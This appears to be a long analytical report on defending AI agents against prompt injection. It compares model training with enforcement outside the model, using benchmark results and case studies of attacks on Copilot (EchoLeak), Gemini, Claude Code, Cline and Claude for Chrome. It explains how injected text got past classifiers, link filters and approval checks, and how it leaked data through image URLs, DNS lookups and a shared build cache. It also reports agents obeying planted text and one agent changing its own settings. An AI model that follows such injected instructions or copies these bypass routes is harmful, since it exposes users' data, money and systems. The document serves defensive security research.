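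The most practical argument for trained defences is that lower success rates prevent harm even if a determined attacker can always get through. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite Google's finding that malicious injections on the web rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Someone who plants text on a web page for any agent that visits can't easily adapt it to each one. Such attacks resemble the fixed texts in benchmarks, which hardened models usually resist.

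The two strongest critical papers both see some value in these defences. Nasr and colleagues write that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that defences in the model can substantially reduce successful attacks. Both object to relying on these defences alone. A hardened model may make an average user much safer, but a company whose secrets are worth millions remains exposed to an attacker willing to pay for a long search for an attack that works.

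There is also reason to expect better results from newer training. StruQ and Meta SecAlign were trained on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues note that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when new attacks were generated against them throughout training, and then only to the kinds of attack used. OpenAI's GPT-Red follows that approach by training attacker and defenders together. PIPETTE doesn't, since its attacker is trained only against the original model and may miss weaknesses that appear after training. The failures of 2025 are therefore weaker evidence against models trained with GPT-Red than against the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

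### A test that would separate the two views

The disagreement is largely about what happens as an attacker makes more attempts. The share of tasks he can break at least once should level off at a low value if training holds, but keep climbing towards 100% if training only slows him down. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries. This is only weak evidence that training holds, because the search often stopped at a high success rate, and the researchers think that running several searches in parallel would have achieved more.

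A decisive test would use current models with the safeguards that customers get. It would need far more than 40 tasks, chosen without regard to whether earlier attacks had broken them. If the true rate of broken tasks were 1%, a test with 40 tasks would find none about two thirds of the time ($0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$). The attackers would include skilled people working for prizes as well as the strongest models, and the results would show how the success rate changes with money spent, not just the rate at one fixed number of tries.

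An attacker's access matters as much as their budget. The most informative test would let attackers practise freely on their own accounts, then give each of them only a few attempts against another user's agent, without telling them the user's task. This is close to what a real attacker can do, and it would measure both how much effort it takes to find an injection and whether the injection can be reused. Some goals should be openly harmful, so that a successful injection also has to overcome the model's refusals. The testers should also report how many legitimate tasks the agent completed.

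Help Net Security already suggests that buyers ask vendors for some of these numbers: how many distinct techniques the testers used, how the agent performed against hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its job. Buyers can't learn any of this from a vendor's count of successful attacks used in training.

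## Which defences would have stopped the attacks on deployed agents?

Benchmarks measure how often an attack succeeds, but they rarely show which part of a real product let it through. Researchers have published detailed accounts of attacks on deployed agents. We can infer from these accounts whether a more resistant model, an enforced boundary or tighter permissions would have stopped each attack. These are only inferences, because the products lacked the stronger defences at the time.

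### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and Teams chats and adding what it finds to the model's context. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that one email from an outsider could make Copilot leak that material (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). They wrote the email so that Copilot's search would match it to many questions. When an employee asked one of those questions, the search added the email to the context alongside the company's documents. The model followed the email's instructions, picked out the most sensitive information it could see and put it in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser then requested the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker's server.

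The employee didn't have to click anything. Copilot had no tool for sending email, so the attack used the ability of its answers to make the browser load an image, a permission that nobody had listed as one of the agent's tools. Anything in the context could leak, including the chat history.

Microsoft had put several safeguards in the way, and the attack got past all of them:

- A classifier checked incoming text for injections. It missed the email because the instructions read like a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI.
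- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise every way of writing a link.
- The browser loaded images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Teams service that would fetch material from any other address on request.
- Copilot normally names its sources, but an instruction in the email stopped it from naming this one.

The attack overcame a safeguard by getting an email past the classifier, but it used none of the role-play or ciphers common in jailbreaks. The email's ordinary, businesslike wording helped it pass the classifier and also gave the model a plausible task to carry out.

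A model that ignored the email would have stopped the attack, but Ravia thinks such emails are inherently hard to detect, since the same sentences could be a real request to an employee. CaMeL's fixed plan would not have been enough by itself, because Copilot searched, wrote an answer and displayed it, just as it would have done without the attack. Labels on the data could have blocked the leak, but only if the software treated displaying an outside image as sending data to whoever runs the image's server.

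Willison's 2025 note, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, classed the attack as another case of the lethal trifecta. Removing outside images and links from answers would have closed the outgoing channel, but Microsoft had tried this without fully succeeding. Keeping outsiders' emails out of the context would also have worked, but it would have made the assistant less useful. Aim's two accounts differ on whether customers could do this. Ravia writes that no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, while Aim Labs' Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, mentions a setting that makes Copilot ignore external email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft's patches reportedly introduced such options, which may explain the difference.

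Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025 and, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, found no exploitation by real attackers. In June 2026, however, The Next Web reported SearchLeak, a chain of three bugs in Copilot's enterprise search discovered by the security firm Varonis. The victim had to click a link, but it led to a genuine Microsoft address. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists login codes, emails and meeting details among the data an attacker could have taken. Copilot still combined private data with input from outsiders, and Varonis had found another way to get the data out.

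### Calendar invitations and Gemini

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, using invitations, emails and shared documents. In the best-known attacks, including the Zoom attack mentioned earlier, the assistant read instructions hidden in the title of a calendar invitation when the user asked about upcoming meetings. Other invitations made it delete an event, open the windows in a researcher's home or switch on the boiler.

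Google had anticipated part of this by restricting how its agents interacted. A coordinating model passed each job to a specialised agent, such as the one for the calendar or home devices. Only the coordinating model could start other agents, and each agent's context stayed private. But the calendar agent had to report the user's meetings to the coordinating model, and its report included the malicious meeting title. In the attacks on home devices, the instructions took effect only after the user sent another message, even a simple thank-you. The coordinating model then started the home agent, which Google's rules allowed.

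The attacks relied on permissions the user had given the assistant for good reasons. Opening a window is an ordinary request, so the attackers had no refusal to overcome. In one scenario, however, the researchers made the assistant read out vicious abuse of its user. A model's training would normally discourage this, so that attack had to work as both an injection and a jailbreak.

An enforced plan would probably have stopped the home attacks, because answering a question about meetings doesn't require a step that opens windows. But the delay gives the attack another chance, because the user's thank-you starts a new turn. If the planning model can see the previous answer, it reads the attacker's title before it makes the next plan. To prevent this, the program would have to hide earlier results from the planning model, as SPA does with saved items.

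Willison's lethal trifecta rule helps less here. Opening a window requires no private data and sends nothing out, so an agent can follow the rule and still open one. Meta's Rule of Two would require supervision only if the designer counted the user's home as a sensitive system.

Users could have set their calendars to block invitations from unknown senders, but this would not stop an attacker they know, such as a colleague or former partner. Google also warns that the setting may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts. Google's response, which Nassi and colleagues include in their paper, combined the usual defences: classifiers to detect injections, stricter handling of web addresses, and user confirmation before sensitive actions.

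The paper uses a risk-assessment scheme to rate 73% of the threats as high to critical, and estimates that mitigations could bring the risk down to medium or lower. Nearly all the attacks received the same top rating for likelihood, so the differences between their scores mostly reflect how much damage the researchers thought each would do. The researchers tested only their own accounts and write that Google's listed defences were either ineffective or not yet in place, so their results can't show whether the classifiers alone would have stopped the attacks.

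### A leak through Claude Code

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack on Claude Code that the blog Embrace The Red published in August 2025. The agent read a code file containing a hidden instruction. It then opened a file of API keys (passwords that programs use for online services) and ran a network-testing command on an address that included the keys. Before connecting to an unfamiliar address, a computer looks it up in DNS, the internet's directory. That lookup sent the keys to a server the attacker controlled.

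Anthropic required the user's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places. It mistakenly let this command run without approval, perhaps because a connection test doesn't look like a way to send a file. The paper doesn't describe any refusal that the attacker had to overcome. Coding agents routinely open configuration files and test connections, and only the combination was harmful.

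Asking for approval might not have helped much. Most testers in Anthropic's later study approved a plainly dangerous command, and a connection test looks much more innocent. The rules in FIDES would suit this case better. Reading the file of keys would mark the agent's context as private, and any command that contacts the network would accept only public data. But somebody would first have to notice that a connection test can send data out over the network.

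Restricting the whole computer environment avoids that problem. If the operating system lets the agent reach only approved servers, and applies the same limit to DNS lookups, nobody has to predict which command an attacker will choose. According to the paper, Claude Code now offers an optional sandbox at this level, alongside permission rules and a model that assesses each action. An owner can also keep valuable keys where the agent can't read them, so that a successful attack doesn't expose them.

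### An issue report and the Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding tool with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its developers added an agent built on Claude to sort its GitHub issues, which are problem reports filed by users. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent by filing an issue.

*Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, describes a program that inserted each issue's title directly into an agent's instructions. The agent could run arbitrary commands, so an attacker could write a title that made it install a software package containing the attacker's code. In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package every time. The attack needed no jailbreak, because installing packages is normal work for such an agent and the package's code ran before the model could inspect it.

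The Hacker News (2026) attributes the flaw to a misconfiguration that gave Claude excessive permissions. Some of those permissions looked limited. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, points out that the agent could read the source code but not change it. An attacker could still reach a release through the cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps to speed up automated jobs. The agent's job shared its cache with a nightly job that published new versions of Cline. Code running in the agent's job could plant files that the nightly job would later run, and the nightly job had access to Cline's publishing credentials.

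Khan reported this on 1 January 2026 and got no useful reply. He published on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. It also tried to cancel the exposed credentials, but someone deleted the wrong one. On 17 February an unknown person used the surviving credential to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. That version stayed available for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security firm StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw isn't malicious, and Rizwan reports that nobody took user data, but the attacker could have used the same access to install something much worse.

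The thief probably used the issue-title injection. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* states with high confidence that someone found Khan's public test project and stole the credentials on 27 January. Khan saw signs of tampering in the nightly job a few days after that date, and calls the agent the most obvious way in. But SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* states that no one has publicly confirmed exactly how the credentials were stolen.

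Model training looks like a weak defence in this case. Opus 4.5 had resisted most single attempts on one of Gray Swan's benchmarks, but a benchmark normally places the attacker's text in a tool result, where the model has been trained not to follow instructions. Cline's program put the title among the developer's own instructions. StruQ and CaMeL would have had the same problem, because both follow whatever the program presents as the instruction. For either to work, the developers would first have had to move the title into the data.

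Any one of several tighter permissions would have stopped the attack. Khan recommended that the agent have no tool for running commands, and Cline has since adopted that rule for any future automation. Cline also stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials and replaced its long-lived publishing token with credentials tied to a particular automated run. Deleting the right token on 9 February, a step that has nothing to do with AI, would also have stopped the attack.

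### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

In July 2026 the firm Manifold Security reported a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI agent security* that the assistant has nine built-in tasks, each started by a user's click. The assistant didn't check whether a click came from the user, so any other extension in the same browser could simulate one and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar.

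The instruction that Claude followed was Anthropic's own, and the attacker only chose when to trigger it. So the attack wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense, and there was no hostile text for a better-trained model to recognise. CaMeL would have planned the task faithfully, because its guarantee depends on the request coming from the user. Nothing checked who had made the request, although ordinary software can distinguish a real click from a simulated one.

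Requiring the user's approval offered some protection. Manifold rates the flaw as high severity by default and critical if the user has let Claude act without asking, because Claude then does the reading silently. The victim must also already have a malicious extension installed, which makes this attack harder to launch than one sent by email.

### Eleven attacks and the principles they violated

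*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses a larger set of eleven attacks to argue for enforcement outside the model, and lists which of its five principles each attack violated. According to the paper, all eleven violated secure information flow, so the table gives only the other principles. The Copilot attack in the table is an earlier one from 2024, not EchoLeak.

| Attack | What the agent or tool did | Other principles violated |
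|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hid private data in a link that the user then clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | Put its own files on a public web server | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT, SpAIware | Saved a memory that leaked later conversations | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | Changed its own settings so that unauthorised commands could run | Tamper resistance |
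| DeepSeek | Produced a script that stole the user's login token | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | Printed hidden control codes that took effect in the user's terminal | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | Copied personal details from a logged-in site to the attacker's page | Human error |
| Devin, secret leaks | Sent stored secrets to the attacker's server | Least privilege |
| Cursor | Leaked secrets after reading a malicious support ticket | Least privilege |
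| Claude Code | Leaked API keys through a network lookup | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | Pasted a command from a web page into a terminal | Least privilege, human error |

The paper argues that these principles, if realised, could have prevented the attacks. This conclusion comes from analysing the attacks afterwards. The researchers did not rebuild the products with the missing controls and run the attacks again. An analyst who already knows how an attack worked can nearly always name a rule that would have blocked it, but it is harder to write that rule beforehand without also blocking legitimate work. For the Operator attack, the paper recommends sandboxing or information-flow control, but acknowledges that building such a mechanism for these models is an open problem.

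The classification also involves judgement. The paper's discussion adds least privilege for SpAIware and two more principles for Cursor, none of which appear in its table for those cases. The table doesn't mark Claude Code for complete mediation, although a command that skipped the approval check seems to be a failure of it. The perfect score for secure information flow means less than it appears to, because the principle is broad enough to cover everything from stealing a login token to an agent accepting instructions from an unknown source.

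The eleven attacks aren't a random sample either. Ten come from Embrace The Red, a blog that is also listed among the paper's author affiliations. The blog's author specialises in getting data out of AI products, so it's unsurprising that data flows where it shouldn't in every case.

### The three approaches, case by case

The next table sets out which measures would probably have broken the five attacks told above.

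| Case | A model that ignores hostile text | A fixed plan or labels on data | Limits on access and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes | Labels, if they cover images in answers | No outside images or links, or no outside email in the context |
| Gemini invitations | Yes | A fixed plan, if the planning model can't see earlier results | Confirmation before using home devices or opening apps |
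| Claude Code | Yes | Labels, if they cover DNS lookups | Network limits that include DNS, or no valuable keys within reach |
| Cline | Yes, but the program presented the text as trusted | Only if the program treats the title as data | No tool for running commands, no shared cache, short-lived credentials |
| Claude for Chrome | No hostile text to ignore | No, since the request appears to be the user's | A check that the click is real, or approval before reading |

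A perfectly resistant model would have stopped four of the five attacks, which is the best argument here for the first approach. But the models and filters in these products were far from perfect, and most are now out of date. Gemini's attackers faced models from early 2025. Developers have since reported large improvements, so these cases don't show how well today's models would resist the same texts.

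Resistance to jailbreaks would have helped much less. Apart from the abusive message in the Gemini study, the attackers asked for actions that look routine: displaying an image, testing a connection, and installing a package. This supports the earlier suspicion that an injection often needs no jailbreak.

Every row includes a limit on access, but the comparison makes these limits look more effective than they were, because in hindsight there is always a permission that somebody could have removed. Four of these products already had such limits, and the attacks got around them. Microsoft allowed images only from approved addresses, but the attack went through an approved Teams service. Google restricted which model could start an agent, but the attack used a calendar agent's report. Anthropic required approval for risky commands, but the attack used a DNS lookup. Cline withheld permission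 to change its code, but the attack used a shared cache. The designers had not recognised any of these routes as a way around their limits.

CaMeL and FIDES would face the same difficulty, because their rules hold only for the channels they cover. In EchoLeak and the Claude Code leak, the decisive step was one that a developer could easily have left out of such rules. The cases support enforcing limits outside the model, where the attacker's wording can't affect them, but they show that finding every channel is the hard part. They can't show how often such limits succeed, since researchers seldom publish attacks that failed.

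### Planted text, successful tests and confirmed harm

Measurements of prompt injection outside the laboratory mix up three things: text that someone has planted, tests in which planted text worked, and harm to real victims. Most published figures concern planted text.

The 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, mentioned earlier, comes from Google's scan of a public web archive that grows by two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The figure doesn't measure how many agents read those pages or obeyed the injections. The scan covered blogs, forums and comment sections but excluded social media. Many of the injections it found were jokes or harmless requests, such as asking an AI to change its tone. The malicious ones were meant to manipulate search results, steal data or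 delete files.

The security vendor Forcepoint reported similar findings in the same week. It found one page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some attackers share tools. Forcepoint searched partly for stock phrases that address an AI directly, a method that is better at finding crude attacks than careful ones. It would miss a text like the EchoLeak email, which never mentioned AI.

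Attackers also plant instructions in the tools that agents install. Ox Security, another vendor, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox found injected or poisoned instructions in 22% of the MCP servers and 26% of the agent skills it flagged as suspicious. MCP servers connect agents to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. None of the skills with such instructions ran code when installed, which is what a conventional scanner would look for. Both percentages cover only components that Ox had already flagged. Ox also found that 82% of them were malicious in the first version it observed, so users would have no earlier, clean version to compare with an update.

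In October 2026 the email security vendor Barracuda described phishing emails with hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, explains that the instructions could make the assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent. The damage happens when the recipient then opens the email. The assistant only needs to be able to write a summary for this kind of attack to work, so most limits on an agent's actions would not stop it. Barracuda didn't disclose how widespread the campaign was.

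Zscaler, also a vendor, went further and tested whether text planted by real attackers worked. It had found a website posing as documentation for a programming library, with hidden instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by paying into the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler sent its own agent to the site in a sandbox, running it on 26 models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that four of them, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, made the payment. On a second site, which impersonated the cryptocurrency service DeBank, two other models judged the fake to be genuine, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site for comparison.

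Four out of 26 is about 15% of the models tested. This differs from the chance that an agent in use would pay, because people use some models far more than others and many agents can't spend money. The test shows that a text written by real criminals, without access to Zscaler's agent, could work on several models unaided. It also suggests that an agent's resistance depends on the rest of its context as well as the model's training.

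Confirmed harm is much rarer. EchoLeak, the Gemini attacks, the Claude Code leak and the Claude for Chrome flaw were all demonstrated by researchers on real products. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production system, but researchers carried it out, and Microsoft reported no affected customers. Only Cline's users received software sent by an attacker, and that software was harmless. The incident's link to prompt injection is probable but unproven.

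The vendors that supply most of these figures also sell protection against the attacks, which gives them a reason to emphasise the threat. But the small number of known victims could understate it. A Copilot user whose data leaked through EchoLeak would have seen an ordinary answer, perhaps with a broken image, and no mention of the email responsible. A company that doesn't record what its agents read and send would have little chance of discovering such a leak.

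## What enforcement outside the model costs and what it misses

Trained defences looked strong until researchers tested them with attacks designed to beat them and measured how much useful work the agents still did. Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES should face an equally strict test. Persuasive wording can't add steps to a fixed plan, so the test has to measure how many legitimate tasks the agent can no longer do, how much the others cost to run, and how much harm an attacker can do without breaking the system's rules.

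### How many tasks survive

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL's published GPT-4o results on AgentDojo with its own measurements of an undefended agent. It also tests the Sanitizer, a language model that filters suspicious instructions out of every tool result.

| | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
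|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |

With no attack, CaMeL completed about 29 percentage points fewer tasks than the undefended agent. Under attack, it completed slightly more, because injections often diverted the undefended agent from its tasks. The two agents' figures come from separate experiments, but the 29-point gap is too large to be explained by the margin of error on CaMeL's 53.6% completion rate, which is 9.9 points either way.

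The Sanitizer also blocked every attack, with a much smaller loss than CaMeL, but the attacks used a fixed injection, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues themselves criticise the benchmark's attacks as weak. The Sanitizer has to process the attacker's text, as did the filters that Nasr and colleagues' search attack bypassed. CaMeL's success in blocking every attack depends much less on how the attacker words the injection.

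Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models. With the policy checks off, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 37.5% with either model. These results suggest that CaMeL can complete most of the tasks with a fixed plan, but that its rules on data block nearly half of those. They cite a similar result from *Language-Based Agent Control*, whose system completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and eight with them on, while CaMeL completed seven.

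A single completion rate for CaMeL means little without details of the setup. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) reports an overall rate of 59.8%. Based on the number of tasks in each setting, CaMeL appears to have completed 29 of 40 workspace tasks, 12 of 16 banking tasks, 12 of 21 Slack tasks and only 5 of 20 travel tasks.

Costa and colleagues describe the loss with FIDES as modest. Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, put the loss at up to 30% for defences of this kind, but they argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it compares a protected agent working without human help to an undefended agent that may take any action. In real products, undefended agents often have to ask for approval before consequential actions.

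They therefore counted the tasks an agent could complete without any approvals, and on this measure outside enforcement makes an agent more useful. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent, which had to ask for approval before every consequential action, completed 24.3% of tasks. Adding labels, so that it had to ask only when an action broke a rule, raised this to 35.5%. FIDES reached 50.1%, and Prudentia, which gives the planning model information about the rules, reached 59.1%.

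The argument holds only if the alternative is an agent that frequently asks for approval. Claude Code now uses an automated reviewer by default, so its users can do most of their work with few interruptions, although the reviewer misses some dangerous commands. For a product like that, the less favorable comparison, with an agent that acts freely, is closer to the choice its owner faces.

### Tokens, time and computer screens

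Protection also makes each task more expensive. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" reports that CaMeL's median token use was 2.82 times the undefended agent's for input and 2.73 times for output.

The delay can be worse. *ToolFence* (2026) timed 200 AgentDojo cases with the model Qwen3-max. The undefended agent took 6.3 seconds on average, and CaMeL took 81.7 seconds because it repeatedly called the model to write and revise code. ToolFence itself took 10.3 seconds. It compares each tool call with a blueprint of expected calls and sends only the unexpected ones to a model for review. The trade-off is that a model again decides whether some actions go ahead. ToolFence's developers took these measurements themselves.

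For agents that use a web browser, *SPIDES* (2026) estimates that each task costs $0.37 to $1.42 with protection, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without it. These estimates are token counts multiplied by list prices.

Agents that operate a whole computer lose more of their ability to complete tasks. Foerster and colleagues tested their version of CaMeL on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Of 109 tasks that an ordinary agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve, the protected agent solved 31 (28%) on its first attempt and 62 (57%) within five attempts. The higher figure applies only if someone can tell which attempt worked. On a real computer, a failed attempt may also have sent a message or changed a file.

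The reported improvement of up to 19% for UI-TARS, a small open model, comes from allowing the protected agent three attempts. On one attempt, it solved 51 of the 339 tasks that software could check, while the unprotected model's score works out to about 60.

This version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES solved about as many tasks within five attempts but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because it sent the planning model the full history again at every step. Choosing one action at a time makes FIDES more flexible, but it uses a very large number of tokens when the agent operates a screen, where a task can take dozens of clicks.

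Prudentia did much better on WASP, a benchmark with imitation GitLab and Reddit sites. Kolluri and colleagues report that it blocked every attack, needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with each of four models. However, the user only asked it to post a comment or upvote a post, and the agent could do both without reading anything a stranger had written.

### A correct plan with the wrong account number

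Suppose a user asks her agent to pay a plumber's invoice, but an attacker has changed the account number in the file. The agent opens the invoice, reads the number and pays that account, as she asked. The attacker gets the money without adding a step to the agent's plan or giving it any instructions.

Garby and colleagues estimated how many of AgentDojo's banking attacks could work this way. In 97 of the 144 pairs of tasks and attacks, the attacker needed an action the plan would never contain, such as a transfer during a request to summarise transactions. A fixed plan generally defeats those attacks without any labels, so these easier cases make up most of a high overall score. In the other 47, the plan's own steps could be enough for the attacker.

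In both attacks that succeeded against their own agent, the user asked it to pay whatever a text file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A rule based on where data came from can either block all payments based on that file or allow whatever the file requests, but it can't pick out the fraudulent request. CaMeL's developers found that the same case beat their system, and they exclude it from the attacks they claim to stop.

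A policy that accepts only trusted account numbers, such as those of the user's saved payees, would protect payments to the usual plumber, but the agent would have to ask before paying a new one.

Even that kind of rule is difficult to write for an agent that clicks on a screen. A rule can check the recipient field in a transfer tool, but a click at a given position might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice in an advertising banner, and their protected agent clicked through to the attacker's site. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code caught simple banners but failed on ones that could replace the frame marking them as advertisements. A second model, asked to confirm each click, struggled to tell fake notices from real ones without also rejecting legitimate clicks, and small changes to a banner's pixels got past it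 too.

### Labels that spread to everything

Suppose the email assistant reads several newsletters for its user and then has to move a meeting at her request. The newsletters are unrelated to the meeting, but they came from strangers. If the model has read them in the same context, a strict rule against consequential actions after untrusted input blocks the calendar change.

This becomes more likely the longer an agent works. If 5% of documents are untrusted and an agent reads 30 chosen at random, the chance that all of them are trusted is

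$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21.$$

About four runs in five would therefore end with the whole context labelled untrusted. Labels for secrecy accumulate in the same way.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested how often labels raise a false alarm. FIDES flagged 94 of 140 cases where untrusted data did not flow into the action. The paper's own system, NeuroTaint, which tries to trace what influenced an action, flagged one. NeuroTaint did worse on 14 harmless cases with several sources about similar topics, flagging all 14, while FIDES flagged nine. FIDES also missed 23 of 40 cases in which data affected the action through the agent's choice of steps. NeuroTaint's developers built the test set, so it might do less well in an independent test.

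A developer could try to keep the labels from spreading by giving different documents to different agents. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated systems with different numbers and kinds of agents, connected in different ways. Better designs reduced the loss of usefulness, but none could fully prevent it. They conclude that developers also need a safe way to remove labels.

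*Sightline* (2026) tests a way to narrow labels by estimating which inputs contributed to a tool call and keeping only their labels. On an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B, this removed half of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. Almost all the attacks in the test kept their labels, and none got a forbidden call past the rule against untrusted data.

The result is promising, but it replaces a guarantee with an estimate. A miss rate measured on a set of test cases doesn't limit how often an attacker can succeed by searching for cases the method misses. Narrower labels need to be tested against the same adaptive attacks that exposed the weaknesses of trained defences.

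### A rule that isn't what the user meant

Suppose a user tells her agent to get quotes from three builders without sharing anything sensitive. The software might treat only files marked private as sensitive. It would then block a floor plan that is marked private but that the builders need, while allowing an unmarked note saying that the house will be empty in August. The agent would be unable to do its job and could expose the user to burglary, even though the monitor enforced the rule perfectly.

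*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states what a correct translation would require. Let $N$ be the user's instructions in ordinary language and $P$ the formal policy. For every action $a$ and every situation $s$ the agent could reach, the two should agree:

$$P \text{ allows } a \text{ in } s \iff N \text{ permits } a \text{ in } s.$$

Software can evaluate the left side, but the right side depends on what the user meant, so any automatic comparison is a judgement that can be wrong. Existing systems typically have a language model translate the instructions and don't check the result.

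*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) proposes a design in which one component, usually a language model, writes both the plan and the policy from the user's request. If it writes them before the agent reads any outside content, an attacker can't influence them, but the model may still misinterpret the request. If the policy has to change during the task, the model may need to read what the agent has found, some of which may come from an attacker.

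The position paper calls for policy generation with formal checks, which it divides into three open research problems. Developers would have to define terms such as "sensitive" for each system, find restricted forms of language in which the comparison is reliable, and limit how far a generated policy can differ from the instructions as the task changes. The paper doesn't evaluate a solution. CaMeLoT, described earlier, checks whether a plan obeys a rule, but someone still has to supply the right rule.

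The benchmark results don't reflect this difficulty, because researchers wrote the policies for known tools and tasks. A company with hundreds of tools would have to write and maintain its own policies.

### Instructions the agent is supposed to follow

A user might ask a coding agent to install a library by following its documentation. The necessary commands are in the documentation, so a planning model that hasn't read it can't put them in a fixed plan. FIDES can let the model read the documentation, but the context then becomes untrusted, and a policy that protects the command tool will block the installation or ask the user.

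*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most defences can't support tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads, such as following a configuration file, and that these tasks are common.

A planning model may find a way around the restriction, which can undo the protection. In one test, Garby and colleagues asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every available tool, so the program could do whatever the file said. With the policy checks off, two attacks succeeded this way. The guarantee still held in a narrow sense, because every action was in the plan, but an attacker who controlled the file could choose which actions ran.

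The best-tested remedy is a controlled exception such as endorsement, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. In Garby and colleagues' agent, the planning model decides what to endorse when it writes the program, before it can see any outside data. Without endorsement, the agent succeeded in 30 of 48 runs instead of 36 with Qwen3.7-plus, and in 26 instead of 31 with MiMo-v2.5. These differences are small, but the agent couldn't do tasks that require acting on a file's contents without endorsement. Endorsement also let through the two fraudulent payments, which the agent blocked when it couldn't endorse the file.

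Prudentia has the user decide instead. Kolluri and colleagues report that it reduced requests to the user by up to 2.5 times on tasks that depend on untrusted content. Their measurements assume that the user answers correctly, but the experiments with approval prompts give reason to doubt this. They left out declassification, the matching exception for secrets, because whether to release private information depends so much on the situation. Prudentia therefore asks the user separately about each action that would release private information.

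Another remedy is to authenticate the source. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a signature on a library's documentation could justify less restrictive labels, though it reports no experiment on this. A signature would expose a forged page or an altered invoice, but the paper warns that verifying the source does not prove the content is safe. Whoever published the unauthorised version of Cline used the project's real credentials, so a check on the publisher alone could have accepted that version.

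### Can software contain a capable agent?

All these systems rely on the enforcing software being secure. The position paper considers the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will find and exploit a weakness in whatever confines it, as agents did in the 2026 break-in at OpenAI and Hugging Face. It replies that the only boundary that failed in that case was an incomplete one.

That is logically correct, but anyone could say the same after any escape, because every escape reveals a route that the controls failed to cover. An advocate of training could likewise say, after every successful injection, that the model hadn't been trained completely. The reply would be stronger if developers specified the whole boundary in advance, gave capable agents plenty of time and money to attack it, and found that it held, but the position paper offers no such test.

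A better argument for enforcement outside the model is that improvements to its rules can accumulate. If a developer narrows the set of allowed actions and the software enforces it correctly, everything that was forbidden before remains forbidden. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat its predecessor on injection tests, yet refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared.

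However, they accumulate only while the agent's access stays the same. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Anthropic says failures have become less likely, while the damage one could do keeps growing. Each new tool can also open a route that the existing rules don't cover.

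The objection is weaker when the attacker relies on injected text. In CaMeL, the model that reads this text has no tools and can only return a value, so making it more capable gives the attacker no new actions. Greater capability can also help the defender, since Foerster and colleagues found that a protected agent's success depended mainly on the quality of its planning model.

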